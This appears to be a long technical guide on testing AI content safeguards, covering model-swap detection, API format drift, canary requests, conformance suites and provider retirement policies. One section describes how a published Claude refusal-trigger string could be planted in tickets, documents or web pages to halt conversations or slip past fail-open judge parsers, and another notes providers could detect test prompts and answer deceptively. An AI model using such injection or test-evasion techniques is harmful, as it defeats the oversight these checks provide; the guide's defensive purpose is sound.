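| Whole answers | Text | 250 | 77% median power against quantization and watermarks, AUROC 0.67 on subtler changes | $146 a year |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 10 | AUROC 0.92 | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | 15 | AUROC 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
| Random choices | Text | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions on model swaps | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

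The yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. For whole answers and log probabilities, the costs cover one round of requests per hour, and each test combines ten rounds.

Operators who buy from a reseller have more reason to test than those who buy from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a difference in behavior, which could have many causes, from evidence that the reseller served another model. Even a match with a specific other model supports the claim of substitution but does not prove it.

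An agent's choice of tool may be more informative than its choice of a color. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a maximum mean discrepancy test to the tools that a model selects in a fixed set of situations.

### Where the tests stop working

The two cheapest methods depend on log probabilities and temperature settings, which some providers have begun to withdraw. Neither method works on GPT-6 Astra, and border inputs don't work with Anthropic's API version 2026-10-21. Operators then have to compare text generated at the default settings, which takes more requests.

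Smaller restrictions interfere less with log-probability tracking. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This would raise the yearly cost of tracking from $0.14 to at most about $1.70.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anybody detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A fault that changes 16% of the answers shifts the overall frequencies only 16% as much as one that changes them all. The number of answers needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so the operator would need about 1/0.16², or roughly 40, times as many.

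A provider could also recognize the test requests and answer them from a stored copy or with the old model. A prompt of "x" sent every hour is easy to recognize. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation would make such deception unwise, but a dishonest reseller may have less reputation to lose. Ordinary-looking prompts, mixed with the application's normal requests, are harder to recognize.

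Contracts may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. These clauses seem unlikely to be aimed at an operator checking a model it pays for, but a company whose safeguards compete with the provider's own probably has more reason to read them carefully.

### What an alarm means for a safeguard

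Frequent tests need a much stricter significance level than 5%. At 5%, hourly tests of an unchanged model would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Even daily tests would raise about 18, enough for a team to start ignoring them.

Many alarms also correctly detect a change that doesn't affect the safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights. An infrastructure change like this can shift the log probabilities slightly and may well leave every verdict unchanged. Gao and colleagues' test also correctly treats a watermark as a change, because the model now chooses different words. But a judge that words its explanation differently may still block the same messages. If the provider regularly changed the secret key that determines which tokens the watermark favors, the operator might get an alarm each time.

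The size of the statistic only roughly indicates how much a change matters. In Gao and colleagues' data, it explained about 39% of the variation in the size of differences in programming accuracy between endpoints.

More seriously, a safeguard can fail without triggering an alarm. When LiteLLM's text safeguards received empty payloads on the Responses API, the models were working normally, so all four tests could have passed every hour. The tests check the model's answers, but not whether the safeguard can find the text, read the verdict or block in time.

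For a judge model, the operator can make the test more relevant by comparing verdicts instead of wording. The operator runs each answer to a stored message through the real parser, which labels it "allow", "block" or "unreadable", and then compares the old and new counts with a chi-squared test. A new explanation style or a watermark raises no alarm unless it affects the verdicts. The test can also detect added formatting marks or a capitalized answer if they make the verdict unreadable.

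Borderline messages are the most useful here, for the same reason that border inputs are useful. If the judge blocked a message 50 times out of 100 before and 70 times out of 100 now, the p-value is about 0.004. The same shift in odds would raise the chance of blocking an obvious attack from 99% to about 99.6%, a change too small to detect with 100 answers. A judge with a fixed temperature of 0 may give the same verdict every time, so the operator would need many different borderline messages instead of many answers to a few.

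Where the API still allows it, a cheap test can run every hour and trigger more expensive checks. If the test raises an alarm, the operator can rerun the verdict comparison, rescore the labelled texts to see whether a threshold needs to change, and send canary requests (harmless test messages that the safeguard must block) through the live system. The canary requests also need to run on a regular schedule, because the hourly test may never detect a change in the message format.

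## Testing the safeguard itself

A test covers the extractor, the parser and the error settings as well as the classifier only if it sends a complete message through the safeguard and checks the output. One such test is not enough, because some faults are in the operator's own code, some come with a provider's release, and some exist only in the production settings.

As an example, take a company whose support agent reaches its models through LiteLLM. Lakera v2 checks requests and answers for personal data and for prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the model an attacker's instructions. A judge model at a second provider checks tool calls. A test suite for this safeguard could have six layers:

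| Layer | When it runs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded messages | On every change to the code or a prompt | Mistakes in the company's code and in gateway updates | Whatever the provider has changed since the recording |
| Contract tests | Daily | Changes to the provider's format | Features that the tests don't use |
| Coverage grid | On every gateway update or new setting | Endpoints and fields that the safeguard does not check | Combinations that are not in the grid |
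| Random cutting of streams | On every code change | Passages lost between stream events | New event types |
| Invented fields and blocks | On every code change | Text that the extractor would skip after a future release | Text that the provider encrypts or keeps on its servers |
| Canary requests | All day, in production | Wrong settings, expired keys, checks that fail open | Attacks unlike the canaries |

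### Recorded messages

The company stores real requests and responses, one for each feature that its agent uses, and replaces any sensitive data in them. For each stored message, a test compares the extractor's output with the full list of texts it should find. For the earlier conversation in OpenAI's Responses format, the test could look like this:

```python
def test_responses_tool_output():
    request = load("responses_tool_output.json")
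    assert extract(request) == [
        "Summarize notes.txt.",
        '{"path": "notes.txt"}',
        "Card on file: 4111 1111 1111 1111",
    ]
```

A test that only checked for a non-empty result would pass with the half-repaired extractor, which finds the user's request but misses the card number.

The developer who writes the list can still forget a field. A second test can guard against this by replacing every string in the message with a unique marker and reporting the markers that the extractor does not return. Someone then reviews the report once and decides which of the missing fields are harmless identifiers.

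The recordings should also include the judge's odd answers, such as a refusal with no content or an answer that breaks off partway. The expected result for these is "unreadable".

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run on every change, including changes to a prompt. When Commey appended general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering questions from retrieved documents, the number of Qwen 2.5's answers that passed the checks fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. A well-meant extra instruction could do similar damage to the company's judge.

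### Contract tests

Recordings go out of date when the provider changes its format. *Contract Test* (2011), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping the recordings for everyday tests and periodically comparing them with the live service. The schedule should depend on how often the service changes, and once a day is enough in many cases. OpenAI's changelog has 19 entries for October 2026, spread over 15 days, so a daily test seems about right for a model provider.

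The live model words its answers differently each time, so a contract test checks their form. For this company it could check that

- every block type and event type is one that the extractor knows,
- every string of more than 20 characters is in a field that the extractor reads or that the developers have exempted,
- the streamed pieces of a tool call join into valid JSON, and
- the real parser can read the judge's answer.

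A daily test finds a change only after the provider has released it. Consumer-driven contract testing can find it earlier. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) explains the idea with a product search service that two applications use. Each search result includes a field showing whether the product is in stock. Neither application uses this field, and filling it in requires a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. But removing the field would break both applications because they check each result against the full schema.

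Robinson proposes that each application write down only what it needs, for example that every product must have a catalogue number, a name and a price. The applications' developers give these assertions to the service's developers, who run them before each release. The service's developers would then learn that they can safely remove the stock field. They would also learn which application would break if they removed the price, and could talk to its owners first.

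This works less well between a safeguard vendor and a large model provider. Robinson limits the method to a single enterprise or a closed community of services. The documentation for Pact, a tool for writing and sharing such contracts, advises against using it for public APIs whose consumers cannot be identified individually, or where the other team does not use Pact. The vendor can still run its assertions against the live API, but it can't stop a release that breaks them. If it tests once a day, a change will have been live for 12 hours on average before the test runs.

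Safeguards also need a stricter contract than Robinson's applications do. In Robinson's example, the service can add a product description without breaking the applications, because they ignore fields they don't need. A safeguard can't safely ignore a new field if the model or the application reads it. Its contract therefore has to rule out text outside the known places, which is the purpose of the 20-character rule above.

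Pact also warns about services that forward a message without checking its contents. Such a service may return status 200 whatever the message contains, so a successful test against it is no evidence that the system behind it can handle the message. A gateway's passthrough routes can work this way, so the company's contract test has to reach the provider itself.

### A test string that became a weapon

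Providers sometimes publish testing aids. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a fixed string that made Claude refuse whenever a developer sent it as a prompt. Developers could use the string to test their handling of refusals without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

Anyone else could use the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker who got it into a support ticket, a retrieved document or a tool's output could stop Claude from responding. Claude would keep refusing as long as the application resent the string with every request. *Blocking Claude*, by the blogger aphyr, describes how website owners could put the string on their pages to end any conversation in which Claude read them.

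The string could also have defeated some safeguards. If it made a judge model refuse, a parser that defaults to "allow" would have let the message through. This would have helped an attacker mainly when the judge was a Claude model and the main model was not, since a Claude main model would have refused as well.

According to Frichette, the string no longer worked as of May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* does not mention it. Developers can still test their parsers with a recorded refusal, but they have lost a safe way to trigger a real one.

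### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks whether a service follows a specification or behaves like a reference system. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes one because many other companies host its open-weight models and the hosted versions do not all behave alike. The suite, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

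It uses two measures. Trigger similarity treats Moonshot's decisions about when to call a tool as the correct ones and calculates the host's F1 score. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls whose inputs fit the tool's schema. Since the model's choices are partly random, even Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% on trigger similarity when Moonshot tested it repeatedly with Kimi K2 0905. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80% for that model. Here are some of the results from November 15, 2025:

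| Host or software | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |

Six of the 14 outside hosts and software packages had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. A safeguard that looks for an email's text in a field called `body` would miss the text if a tool call put it in a differently named field. The suite needs both measures because schema accuracy alone would not detect a problem like Groq's, whose tool calls were all valid but often came at different points from those of Moonshot's API.

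The suite also uncovered a silent failure in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the first run produced only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that it did not recognize, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the text instead of calling a tool.
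- vLLM turned empty strings into lists of text blocks. Kimi's prompt template expected a string and printed the list, brackets and all, into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser expected tool call IDs such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a valid call.

After the repairs, successful calls rose to 1,007. In both runs, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed, so an operator who monitored only the completion rate would have seen no difference between the broken and repaired versions.

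Moonshot has since built a larger suite of six benchmarks that also covers images and long outputs. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it is better suited to checking a new host than to daily use. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test before users run into problems. This is close to what Robinson had in mind, although the hosts run Moonshot's tests.

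None of this tests a safeguard directly. Neither do the tests for Open Responses, a vendor-neutral specification based on OpenAI's Responses API. Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* lists 17 tests, including ones for streaming, tool calling and compaction, and all of them test servers. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Open Responses* that there was no equivalent for clients, the programs that receive the messages. A safeguard has to read the messages as a client does, so its developers have to write client tests themselves.

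### A grid of endpoints and content types

The company can test its coverage by temporarily replacing the provider with a stub, a small server that returns stored answers and records every request it receives. The tests then cover every combination of

- three endpoints (Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic Messages),
- streaming on or off, and
- seven places for text (a user message as a string, a user message as a block, the developer's instructions, a tool description, a tool's output, the model's answer and the arguments of a tool call).

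That makes 3 × 2 × 7 = 42 cells. For the five places in a request, the test puts a forbidden text in the place being tested and checks that it never reaches the stub. For the other two, the stub returns the forbidden text and the test checks what the application receives. Each cell also needs a harmless message that must get through. Without it, a gateway that rejected everything because of an expired key would pass every cell.

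The grid needs a forbidden text of each kind, because a safeguard can stop one kind and let another through. For example, operators can set LiteLLM's Lakera integration to `monitor` during a trial, so that it logs flagged requests and lets them through. But if the check runs before the model call and finds only personal data, the integration masks the data even in this mode. If somebody forgot to switch to `block` after the trial, prompt injections would reach the model, but card numbers would still never reach the stub in the cells that Lakera covers. A grid that used only card numbers as forbidden texts would therefore miss the mistake. With one forbidden text of each kind and one harmless text, the grid has 42 × 3 = 126 tests.

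The tests should also specify the expected action. In earlier versions of the integration, the setting `block` masked personal data and let the request proceed. Now `block` rejects the request, and operators who want the old behavior must choose `mask`.

NeuralTrust gives operators a small version of this test for its TrustGuard safeguard. Operators first send a normal request, which should produce one log entry for the input and one for the output. They then send a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around the model's rules), which should produce a single entry with the status `block`, because the model never receives it. If normal requests produce only an input entry, the operator has forgotten to turn on the output check.

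A grid can't cover an endpoint that nobody thought of. The company can reduce this risk by listing every combination of endpoint, streaming mode and block type in its recent traffic and reporting any that the grid lacks. LiteLLM's coverage test of Lakera, for instance, leaves out messages between agents and tool calls made through MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools. It is safer to treat a missing combination as unprotected until somebody has tested it.

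### Cutting and altering the messages

The developers can use the recorded messages to simulate changes that the provider has not made yet. For streams, they join the text and cut it in new places, as Frost did for Bee's output filter. The card number in the earlier examples has 19 characters with its spaces, so there are 18 ways to cut it into two pieces and 153 ways to cut it into three, few enough to test them all. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide it in total, so the developers test only a random sample of the finer cuts. The test should save its random seed so that a developer can repeat any failure.

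The test should also count how many characters of the number reached the user before the block, because a safeguard that releases text before checking it would otherwise pass. A classifier's verdict may reasonably depend on where the text is cut, so it makes more sense to measure how often the classifier catches the same harmful answers at 1, 6, 18 and 55 tokens per event, roughly the range that McDonald and Bar Or measured.

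A test can simulate a format change by inserting a block of an invented type that contains forbidden text, adding an invented field to a known block, or renaming a field. The correct result depends on the company's rule for unknown content. If the rule is to allow such content and raise an alarm, the safeguard fails the test only when it lets the text through without an alarm.

A test that renamed `messages` to `input` would have reproduced much of LiteLLM's gap on the Responses API. The test would have failed because the extractor would have found no text and raised no alarm. The developer could have written it without knowing anything about the Responses API, since a short program can rename each field in turn for every recorded message.

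### Canary requests and their arithmetic

Production often uses different keys, time limits and settings from the test environment. Canary requests go through the live system, so they test the settings that protect users. As in the grid, harmless requests have to accompany them.

A canary's text determines what it tests. If the company adds an invented phrase to its blocklist and uses that phrase as the canary, the canary tests whether text reaches the check and whether the gateway acts on the result. But the safeguard would still block the phrase if the classifier had stopped working. To test the classifier, the company needs a text that only the classifier would catch, such as a mild prompt injection that asks the model to reply with a particular word.

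Suppose the safeguard blocks all of n canaries. If it misses a share m of such texts, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 canaries, m is 0.99%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. This assumes that the canaries are independent and resemble the texts the company cares about. Three hundred copies of one sentence sent to one endpoint provide little more evidence than a single test.

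A similar calculation gives the number of canaries needed to find a fault that affects only some routes, where a route is a combination of, say, endpoint, model and region. If a share f of the routes is broken and each canary takes a random route, at least one of n canaries hits the fault with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the company needs this many:

| Share of routes affected | Canaries needed | Time at one canary every five minutes |
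|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 70 minutes |

If the company can list its routes, it should test each one in turn instead of choosing at random. If one of 20 routes is broken, this finds it with at most 20 canaries. Random choice is useful for things the company cannot control or list, such as which of several servers handles a request.

Canaries usually cost little. A working safeguard blocks an input canary before it reaches the main model, so the company pays only for the check. On GPT-6 Luna, at OpenAI's September prices, a judge call with 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens costs $0.00006, or about $32 a year at one call per minute. An output canary costs more because the main model has to write an answer. On GPT-6 Sol, 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens cost $0.0015, or about $790 a year at one canary per minute and $13 at one per hour.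 Reasoning tokens would add to these costs.

A more serious objection is that canaries may trigger the provider's own abuse detection. The judge's provider receives input canaries even when they are blocked, and the main provider receives any that the safeguard fails to block. The company should therefore use texts that would do no harm if they got through, such as test card numbers and invented customer records. It can also give canaries their own `safety_identifier`, a label that OpenAI's customers send to distinguish their end users. OpenAI's safety dashboard groups blocked Responses requests by this label, so the company could see whether OpenAI was blocking its canaries. However, the label doesn't exempt canaries from OpenAI's checks. OpenAI's monitoring of agents on GPT-6 Astra can stop a conversation for review, presumably including a test conversation. *Contract Test* advises talking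 to the supplier before testing against a production service, which seems sensible here.

Canaries cover only known attacks, so they cannot measure how well a classifier handles new ones. The company still needs people who try to break its safeguard. But a known attack is enough to detect an empty payload, an expired key or a wrong setting, because those faults let through known attacks as well as new ones.

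### Signals from live traffic

Canaries test the routes they take, while measurements of ordinary traffic cover every request. Five measurements would be particularly useful:

- the number of characters inspected per request, and their share of all the text in the request,
- the share of requests in which the extractor found no text,
- the share of unreadable verdicts,
- any block or event types that the extractor did not recognize, and
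- the share of requests blocked, separately for each model version.

The following table shows how these would have responded to the extractor that found nothing in Responses requests, and to the half-repaired one that found only the user's text:

| Signal | Extractor that finds nothing | Half-repaired extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text inspected | Falls to 0 | Falls to 27% for the recorded message above (20 of 74 characters) |
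| Empty extractions | Rise to 100% | Little change |
| Unreadable verdicts | No change | No change |
| Unknown types | None, because the extractor never gets as far as the blocks | Reports `function_call` and `function_call_output` |
| Block rate | Falls to 0 | Falls, if harmful text arrives in tool output |

Empty extractions would have revealed the complete gap fastest. If 2% of requests normally contain no text and these are spread at random, the chance of three empty extractions in a row is 8 in a million. The block rate reacts more slowly. If the safeguard normally blocks 0.5% of requests, a run without blocks must reach 598 requests before its probability falls below 5%.

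These numbers apply only if the company measures each endpoint separately. If the Responses endpoint carries 10% of the traffic, a complete failure there lowers the overall block rate from 0.5% to 0.45%, a change too small to notice. The company also has to leave canaries out of the block rate. With 10,000 real requests a day, the safeguard blocks about 50, while one canary per minute adds another 1,440 blocks.

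Some products already report part of this. For safeguards in Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives the number of characters checked and the total. If a gateway sent Bedrock an empty text, both counts would presumably be 0, and the ratio would be useless. The gateway therefore has to count the total itself from the original request, using code separate from the extractor's.

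AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists other counts, including the number of calls and the amount of text they used. Empty payloads would leave the number of calls unchanged, but the amount of text per call would drop sharply. When AWS receives too many requests, it rejects, or throttles, some of them and counts these as neither calls nor errors. An operator whose safeguard fails open therefore also has to monitor the separate count of throttled requests, because content could go unchecked during heavy traffic while the error rate stays at zero.

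Unreadable verdicts show when a judge refuses, though they would not have revealed the empty payload. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates misses refusals. In a batch job, a refused request counts as "succeeded".

### When the test tools disappear

Providers can also withdraw the tools for running such tests. OpenAI's Evals platform let developers store test cases and grade a model's answers. *Deprecations* records that OpenAI announced the platform's end on June 3, 2026, made existing tests read-only on October 31, and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on November 30. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool. It set the same shutdown date for reusable prompt objects, which let developers store prompts on its servers. A company that kept both its judge's prompt and the tests for that prompt with OpenAI had 180 days to move them.

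Moving is easier if the company keeps the recorded messages, expected results and judge's prompts as ordinary files in its own code repository, and uses a provider's platform only to run them. The judge model will also be retired eventually. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field for each model, which the daily contract test can read to warn the company in time to test a replacement.

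## What providers promise today and what safeguards would need

Daily tests find a provider's change only after it has gone live, so any earlier warning has to come from the provider. The large providers publish promises about their message formats and how long their models will remain available, but they wrote these mainly for ordinary applications, which, unlike safeguards, can usually ignore anything new.

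### Compatibility within an API version

Anthropic ties its promise to the version date that every request must include. OpenAI has a single version, `v1`. Google has a stable `v1` and a `v1beta` for newer features, and compares them in *API 版本說明*, the Chinese edition of its guide to API versions. OpenRouter's *API Versioning* describes a single version that changes continuously, with no way to pin a date.

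| Provider | What it keeps | What it may change within the version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existing input and output parameters | New optional inputs, new output values and event types, the conditions for specific errors |
| OpenAI | Compatibility "whenever reasonably possible" | New endpoints, fields and event types, the order of fields, the length and format of identifiers |
| Google (`v1`) | Full support for existing features | Any non-breaking change |
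| OpenRouter | Existing fields and parameters, unless it announces a breaking change | New endpoints, fields, status codes and union variants |

Union variants are the alternative forms a field can take, such as the different types of content block. A new block type is therefore a compatible change at OpenRouter, and Anthropic's right to add output values seems to cover it too. Anthropic released no new API version between June 2023 and October 2026, so safeguards received every block type it introduced in that period without a change in version number.

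OpenRouter advises developers to ignore response fields they don't recognize. This works for a shop's website, which doesn't need those fields, but a safeguard that follows the advice won't check any text they contain.

The promises are also narrower than they look. Anthropic keeps a parameter within a version, but its *Model deprecations* explains that a new model can reject a deprecated one, as happened with `temperature`. A field can also remain but lose its contents, as file names did in Anthropic's activity feed. Google's client libraries use `v1beta` by default, so many operators may have the weaker promise without knowing it. An older English edition of Google's *API versions explained* warned that `v1beta` was "subject to rapid and breaking changes". The newer edition says more mildly that Google may adjust `v1beta` features in response to feedback.

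### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

None of this keeps the model's behavior the same. OpenAI tells developers to expect changes between snapshots and recommends that they pin a snapshot and run their own evaluations.

OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` shows the kind of change that a pin avoids. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, and updated it on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, or about once every six weeks. The alias also changed meaning. Until June it was the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August it has been the latest model for ChatGPT's paying users. OpenAI recommends other models for production.

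Suppose a company used this alias for a judge and needed two weeks after each change to rerun its labelled messages and adjust the threshold. The judge would have run without a completed test for 56 of the 203 days, and the November update would have started another two-week gap. With a pinned snapshot, the company could do the same work before switching.

A pin lasts only until the provider retires the model:

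| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | 404 error |
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants and image models; previews may get about 2 weeks | The API refuses them |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date normally set 18 months ahead, at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 410 error, unless Microsoft has upgraded the deployment |
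| Google's Gemini API | Between 0 and 29 days in the cases below | Google sends them to a newer model |

Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice in all six retirement announcements from December 2025 to November 2026, down from about six months in two earlier announcements in 2025. Judging by the dates in their names, the models it has retired since June 2026 or will retire in January lasted 12 to 15 months. Anthropic now gives each new model an earliest possible retirement date. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was October 15, 2026, so a company that uses Haiku 4.5 as a judge could learn at any time that it has 60 days to move to another model, such as Haiku 5.5, on which several common ways of writing a judge no longer work.

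OpenAI doesn't always seem to keep to its own minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Three months is the minimum it promises for specialized variants, which these snapshots don't appear to be.

The notice may also not reach the people who need it. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are using the model, and Microsoft emails the owner of the subscription. If a safeguard's judge runs on the customer's account, the email goes to the customer, and the vendor who has to adapt the judge may never see it.

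Microsoft makes the strongest promise. It says that the weights and APIs of a generally available model in Foundry, its service for hosted models, stay fixed, and that security patches do not affect the outputs. Customers with standard deployments can have Microsoft move them to a different model when a new default appears, when their current model retires, or never. If they choose never, they get errors at retirement. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1.

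A model's retirement date also depends on the host. Microsoft set October 1, 2026 as the retirement date for the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, while OpenAI is keeping it available through its own API until January 14, 2027. An operator whose gateway uses both hosts has to track two retirement schedules.

Requesting a stable model by its full name on Google's Gemini API doesn't guarantee a response from that model. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and announced in the same changelog entry that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`. On September 18, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, Google deprecated two of them on November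 2. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has breaking API changes.

The next redirection, from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, is due on December 15, two weeks after the announcement. Google warns that Carbon may use more thinking tokens on complex tasks and advises developers to review their output limits. A judge with a tight output limit could start returning verdicts that are cut off.

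Google says that a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns a 404 error instead of being redirected. For a safeguard that fails open, redirection is probably safer on the first day, since the judge still works at least partly. But somebody is likely to notice a stream of 404 errors within hours, while a redirected judge can run unnoticed for months with a parser and threshold that were never tested on the replacement model.

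Even a pinned model can change a little. On March 13, 2026, OpenAI fixed the image encoder of GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. On November 3, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries its watermark, which might change a borderline verdict. A model can also become unavailable without being retired. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and announced on July 1 that it had restored access, so customers had lost access for part of that time.

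### What a safeguard needs from a provider

The most useful thing a provider could publish is a complete list of the places where text can appear. Such a list could often be built from existing documentation. OpenRouter, for example, maintains an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of its endpoints and fields, and a program could use it to list every field that holds a string. That list would be far too long, because identifiers, encrypted signatures and the model's answers are all strings. The specification lacks labels that distinguish readable text from identifiers and encoded data. With such labels, a vendor could generate both the extractor's list and its exceptions instead of maintaining them by hand.

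Anthropic's capability fields are a partial substitute. Since March 18, 2026, its Models API has returned a `capabilities` object for each model. The entries listed in Anthropic's *Models* include citations, thinking, context management and server tools. A gateway could save this object daily and raise an alarm when it changes. For example, if `compact_20260112` becomes `true` for a model, the extractor should be ready for compaction blocks.

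These fields describe what a model supports, though, not where its text will be. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both support thinking, but by default 4.7 returns an empty field where 4.6 returns a readable summary. The fields are also easy to misread. Since October 6, two have shared the name `code_execution`. According to Anthropic, the one under `server_tools` indicates whether the model accepts the code execution tool, while the older one indicates whether code can call the request's other tools.

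Open Responses, a shared specification OpenAI announced on January 15, 2026, could reduce the number of formats a vendor has to support. But a list based on it becomes incomplete when a provider adds a feature of its own. OpenAI added programmatic tool calling to its Responses API six months after the announcement.

A list is of limited use if it changes on the day of the release. If the vendor needs u days to update the extractor, the customer needs c days to install the update, and the provider gives N days' notice, the gap in protection lasts

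max(0, u + c − N) days.

With u = 10 and c = 20, a change without notice leaves a gap of 30 days, plus the time needed to discover it. On May 6, 2026, Google announced that its Interactions API would return the answer under `steps` instead of `outputs`. The new format became the default 20 days later, and Google scheduled the removal of the old one for 13 days after that. An operator who did nothing to keep the old format would have had a gap of 10 days, while one who kept it until its removal would have had 33 days to adapt and no gap.

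The notice also has to cover changes that affect safeguards. When Google replaced its preview Antigravity agent on September 17, it told developers who read only the final text to change only the agent's name. A safeguard that inspects the agent's tool calls needed further changes, because the text of a new file had moved from `content` to `CodeContent` and edits now arrived in `ReplacementContent`. Google scheduled the old agent's shutdown for 18 days after the replacement.

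Vendors could follow such changes automatically if every provider had a machine-readable feed. OpenRouter generates its changelog from the differences between successive specifications, publishes it as an RSS feed, and tags incompatible changes as "Breaking". A safeguard vendor that filtered by that tag would miss new block types, which OpenRouter counts as non-breaking. A separate tag for new places where text can appear would solve this.

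Anthropic could send such notices directly through organization webhooks, which it has offered in beta since October 20. These send a message to a customer's server, so far only when Anthropic restricts or bans one of the customer's own users and when the restriction ends.

Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in its documentation for a model that still works but is closed to new customers. In its API, Microsoft calls that stage `Deprecating` and uses `Deprecated` for a model that has already been retired. A monitor that follows the documentation and checks the API for `Deprecated` would raise its alarm only after the judge had stopped working.

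A safeguard would also benefit from a way to refuse content it cannot read. A gateway can withhold an unknown block from the application, but if the block reports a tool that ran on the provider's servers, the tool has already run. It would be better if clients could list the types they understand in each request, and the provider returned an error before using any other. Anthropic's beta headers work roughly like this while a feature is in beta, but once it leaves beta, its new elements can reach every customer. When cache diagnostics left beta on September 23, Anthropic began to include a `diagnostics` field in every response, set to `null` for customers who had not asked for it. This field was harmless, but one containing text could arrive the same way.

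A safeguard that joins the pieces of a streamed response and cuts the text into its own windows needs the provider to specify which event types carry text and which event ends the text, and to promise that the joined pieces give the complete text. It doesn't need a promise about the size of events. A maximum event size would mainly help operators predict delays.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to share some of this information. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These obligations have applied since August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

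The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the technical means needed to integrate the model, and the modality, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. "Format" probably does not cover the types of content block, because the annex describes the model and not the API through which a company sells it, though a vendor might argue otherwise. A description such as "Text and images in, text out, up to one million tokens" might satisfy the requirement for inputs and outputs.

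The duty to keep the documentation up to date covers later changes, but Article 53 sets no period of advance notice, so a provider that updated its documentation on the day of a release would seem to comply. The Act allows providers to protect trade secrets and exempts most models under free and open-source licenses from the documentation duty.

Safeguard vendors may not be entitled to the documentation. Providers owe it to companies that integrate the model. These include the company that runs the support assistant and a vendor that uses the model as a judge, but arguably not a vendor whose software only reads the assistant's messages. That last kind of vendor would have to ask its customer for the documents.

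Article 25 may be more useful to companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires these companies and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the companies need to comply. It doesn't mention message formats, but it gives the companies a legal reason to negotiate them. The rules for high-risk systems take effect later than those for models.

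### Terms for a contract

The promises described above are in documentation, which providers can rewrite, as Google did with `v1beta`. A company that wants a firmer promise needs to have it written into its contract. Small customers are unlikely to get special terms, but a bank, a government or a large gateway might.

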